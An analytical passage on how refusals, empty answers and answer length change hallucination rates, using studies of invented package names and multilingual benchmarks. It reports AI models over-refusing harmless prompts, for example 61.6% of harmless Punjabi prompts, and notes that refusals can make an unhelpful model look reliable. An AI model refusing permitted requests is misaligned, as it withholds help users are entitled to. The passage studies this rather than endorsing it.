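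An average biography contains around 20 unsupported facts, so the answer-level rate would be close to 100% in every language.

With a more accurate model, the answer-level rate could even be lower in the low-resource languages than in English. Suppose the biographies are as long as before, but only 2.0% of facts are false in English and 3.7% in the low-resource languages, which is about the same ratio as before. If errors are independent, 81% of the English biographies would contain a false fact, compared with 72% of those in the low-resource languages.

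## Refusals and empty answers: invented package names in two programming languages

Chataigner and colleagues removed failed biographies before scoring the rest. A study that keeps failed responses can rank the same models differently, because a refusal contains nothing false but still counts as a response. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often five language models generate names of nonexistent Python and JavaScript packages. The arithmetic is the same for these programming languages as for English and Icelandic.

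A package is ready-made code that programmers install from a public registry, PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Invented names are a security risk because an attacker can register one and publish malware under it.

### Checking names against the registries

Churilov sent each model the same 39,969 programming requests. About half came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model wrote the rest. The models returned 199,840 responses, five fewer than expected. A program collected package names from install commands and from import statements, the lines of code that load a package. Churilov then looked up the suspect names in the live registries by two methods, in two rounds a day apart. A name counted as invented only if all four lookups failed to find it, or if someone registered it after the model used it.

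Looking up a name is more reliable than using a trained detector, but it can still give the wrong result. Python code often loads a package under a different name from the one used to install it, as when `import cv2` loads opencv-python. Excluding such import names and checking the live registries lowered every model's rate by about a fifth compared with earlier versions of the study. The list of import names covers only about 1,157 common ones, so some correct Python code probably still counts as wrong. JavaScript rarely has this problem because its import names normally match the package names.

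### The same model comes last and first

The mention-level rate, the counterpart of the token-level rate, is the share of package mentions that are invented. The answer-level rate covers all responses, including refusals. A refusal is any response, including an empty one, in which the model declined or returned no usable code. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Churilov's figures.

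| Model | Mention-level rate | Answer-level rate | Refusals | Answer-level rate without refusals | Mentions per non-refused response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% | 0.71 |

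GPT-5.4-mini has the highest mention-level hallucination rate of the five models but the lowest answer-level rate. It refused almost a third of the requests. Refusals name no packages, so they don't affect the mention-level rate, but they enlarge the denominator of the answer-level rate. Dividing its answer-level rate of 2.15% by the 68.49% of requests it did not refuse gives 3.1%, which moves the model from lowest to third lowest.

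The remaining differences come mostly from how many packages each model names. The formula used for OpenAI's claims, A = k × c / g, applies here with package names in place of claims. The number of invented names per flagged response (g) matters little because it is between 1.1 and 1.3 for all five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invents a smaller share of its package names than DeepSeek V3.2, but more of its responses contain an invented name because it names 1.06 packages per non-refused response, compared with DeepSeek's 0.67. Since the average response names less than one package, the mention-level rate is higher than the answer-level rate for every model, the opposite of the usual pattern in long text.

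The reversal between GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is unlikely to be chance, since Churilov found Sonnet significantly better by mentions and significantly worse by responses. Without refusals, Sonnet's disadvantage by responses shrinks from 0.6 points to about 0.25, or 1.7 standard errors, which could be chance. GPT-5.4-mini's last place by mentions is less certain, because it is not significantly worse than Gemini or DeepSeek.

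Refusals can also affect the mention-level rate by changing which requests get an answer. On Stack Overflow questions, GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest mention-level rate of the five models, at 1.5% and 1.8% on the two sets. On requests written by a language model, its rates are 5.4% and 6.3%. Its overall rate of 5.02% implies that roughly 80% of its package mentions came from the model-written requests, compared with about 70% for the other models. If that share were 70%, its overall rate would be about 4.6%, slightly below those of Gemini and DeepSeek. GPT-5.4-mini may have refused more of the Stack Overflow questions or answered them with fewer packages.

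Churilov also ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so the model may refuse less often in ordinary use.

### Python against JavaScript

All five models do worse in Python than in JavaScript by both rates, but the gap is much wider at the answer level.

| Model | Mention-level, Python | Mention-level, JavaScript | Ratio | Answer-level, Python | Answer-level, JavaScript | Ratio |
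|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.1 | 4.15% | 0.69% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 3.1 | 5.11% | 0.60% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 2.1 | 5.88% | 1.11% | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 1.9 | 4.68% | 0.81% | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.2 | 3.85% | 0.59% | 6.5 |

The published rates imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 names about 1.26 packages per response in Python and 0.50 in JavaScript, counting refusals as responses. The answer-level gap therefore splits into three factors:

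8.5 = 3.1 × 2.5 × 1.1

A package name is 3.1 times as likely to be invented in Python as in JavaScript, and Python responses contain 2.5 times as many names. A third, smaller factor is that flagged JavaScript responses contain slightly more invented names each, so the same number of invented names is spread over fewer responses.

JavaScript responses average 0.50 package mentions, so about half or more must name no package. These responses can't contain an invented name, so they lower the answer-level rate without affecting the mention-level rate. Many may be good answers, since code that runs in a web browser often needs no package. Sonnet's responses are 8.5 times as likely to include an invented package name in Python as in JavaScript, while each package name it suggests is 3.1 times as likely to be invented.

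The way the program collects names may exaggerate the difference. It finds Python install commands anywhere in a response, but JavaScript ones only inside code blocks. If it misses JavaScript names at random, the mention-level rate stays the same on average while the answer-level rate falls.

Refusals could also account for part of the gap, but Churilov doesn't break them down by programming language. If all of Sonnet's refusals were in JavaScript, its answer-level hallucination rate, excluding refusals, would be 5.5 times as high in Python as in JavaScript. If they were all in Python, it would be 14 times as high. An overall refusal rate therefore isn't enough to correct a comparison between languages.

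### Should refusals count?

The main argument for keeping refusals in the denominator is that a refusal misleads nobody. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that "errors are worse than abstentions" and that tests encourage guessing when they reward only correct answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Over all questions, o4-mini's error rate is 2.9 times as high. If abstentions are left out, the error rates are 76% and 54%, and o4-mini's is only 1.4 times as high.

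If refusals count in the denominator, a model that refuses everything has a hallucination rate of zero, so an unhelpful model can look reliable. A rate that includes refusals is also the wrong figure for someone who already has an answer and wants to know how far to trust it.

Excluding unanswered questions from the error rate can reverse a ranking. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions about local culture in 11 languages, asking each question five times. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest share of wrong answers, at 21.7%, but gave no definite answer 38.8% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong 29.6% of the time and gave no definite answer only 2.6% of the time. Among attempted questions, Gemini had the lower error rate, at 30% against Claude's 35%.

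Which model is preferable depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a non-answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses λ points. Gemini was correct 67.9% of the time and Opus 39.5%, so Opus scores higher only if

39.5 − 21.7λ > 67.9 − 29.6λ

which requires λ to be above 3.6. Opus is therefore the better choice only where one wrong answer does more harm than three or four correct ones do good. In the SimpleQA comparison, gpt-5-thinking-mini comes out ahead as soon as λ exceeds 0.04, because it gives up almost no correct answers by abstaining.

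Crediting refusals makes the most sense when models refuse because they don't know the answer, but they often refuse for other reasons. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and let them abstain. When the correct answer was among the options, abstention ranged from 0% to 63% across models. Replacing the correct answer with another wrong one should have made abstention far more common, but it increased by only five percentage points on average. In this test, abstention depended much more on the model than on whether a correct answer was available.

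Other results link unanswered questions more closely to a lack of knowledge. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares questions on widely known topics with questions on topics that have a Wikipedia page in only one language. GPT-4o left less than 1% of the questions on widely known topics unanswered, and 19% of those on single-language topics. For o1-mini, the figures were 4% and 42%. But QwQ-Plus left 42% and 45% unanswered, so lack of knowledge can't be the main reason in its case.

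A model deserves even less credit for an empty response than for a refusal, since an empty response may come from a technical failure. The per-answer token share S is also undefined for a response with no tokens, so a study has to drop such responses or count them as zero. Counting them as zero lowers S in the same way as it lowers the answer-level rate.

### Refusals in natural languages

Jiang and colleagues tested models in nine languages, and their results show how unanswered questions can hide or create a gap between two languages. The table covers the questions on topics specific to one language, and its last column is calculated from their figures.

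| Model | Language | Not answered | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Hungarian | 51.2% | 40.9% | 83.9% |
| o1-mini | Vietnamese | 20.7% | 62.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | Korean | 26.2% | 40.5% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | Vietnamese | 8.7% | 39.1% | 42.9% |

o1-mini seems much worse in Vietnamese than in Hungarian when all questions are counted, with a gap of 21 points. Among the questions it attempted, it is slightly worse in Hungarian. GPT-4o has almost the same error rate in Korean and Vietnamese over all questions, but is 12 points worse in Korean on those it attempted. Each language has only about 80 to 130 attempted questions, so both gaps among attempted questions could be due to chance. That is less likely for the 21-point gap, which is about three standard errors wide.

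The questions also differ between languages, so the Hungarian ones may have been harder. Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, avoided this problem by giving models the same mathematical problems, some solvable and some not, in English, French and Greek. When the prompt allowed models to call a problem unsolvable, Gemma and Qwen models wrongly called solvable problems unsolvable more often in French and Greek than in English. Under an ordinary prompt, the Qwen models made this mistake less often in Greek than in English, so the direction of the difference depends on the prompt.

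Two Llama models, one adapted to French and the other to Greek, each abstained most in the language it was adapted to. They recognised more of the unsolvable problems in that language, but also rejected more of the solvable ones. Calling a solvable problem unsolvable is a false statement, so some abstentions arguably count as hallucinations. The same applies when a model wrongly replies that an article doesn't contain the answer.

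Claude Opus 4.7, a recent commercial model, also seems to abstain more in some languages than in others. In Chen and colleagues' results, it answered at most 11% of the Chinese questions and 17% of the Thai ones correctly. If all its other responses in those two languages were wrong, they would make up about 212 of its 231 wrong answers per run, leaving an error rate of only about 2% in the other nine languages. That rate is implausibly low, so it more likely declined to answer many of the Chinese and Thai questions, and its low overall error rate partly reflects these non-answers.

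Safety refusals don't consistently rise or fall from high-resource to low-resource languages. In *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark, none of GPT-4o's 400 open-ended responses in English were refusals, compared with 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. Three newer models refused at most 0.25% of the time in any of the nine languages, too rarely to affect a comparison. But *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found the reverse for GPT-5.2, which refused 169 neutral prompts about social groups in English and none in Swahili. The study suggests that certain English wordings trigger these refusals, perhaps because developers do most safety training in English.

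In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, the open model Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. The Qwen and Llama models refused around 22% to 33% in most languages, while Grok 3 and GPT-4o refused the fewest.

A hypothetical example shows how refusals at this level affect the two rates. A model refuses 2% of questions in one language and 60% in another. When it answers, 20% of its answers are wrong in each language. Refusals are 15 tokens long and contain no errors. A long wrong answer has a fifth of its tokens flagged, and a short one has all of them flagged.

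| Rate, with refusals included | Refuses 2% | Refuses 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-level rate | 19.6% | 8.0% |
| Token-level rate, 300-token answers | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Token-level rate, 5-token answers | 18.8% | 3.6% |

The answer-level rate falls in proportion to the share of questions refused, whatever the length of the answers. The token-level rate hardly changes when answers are long, because the refusals add little text. When answers are one line long, the refusals are longer than the answers, so the token-level rate falls more than the answer-level rate. Long refusals without errors may therefore be another reason why Qwen3-0.6B's token-level rate in Danish was so low relative to its answer-level rate.

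Researchers must also decide how to count answers in the wrong language. Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues (2025), in *BHRAM-IL*, tested 14 models in English and four Indian languages and found that 16% to 47% of responses were in the wrong language, depending on the model. They count these as a separate kind of hallucination, whereas Chataigner and colleagues dropped such answers. A correct English answer to a question in Odia would therefore raise the hallucination rate under the first rule, leave it unchanged under the second, and lower it under a rule that checks only the facts.
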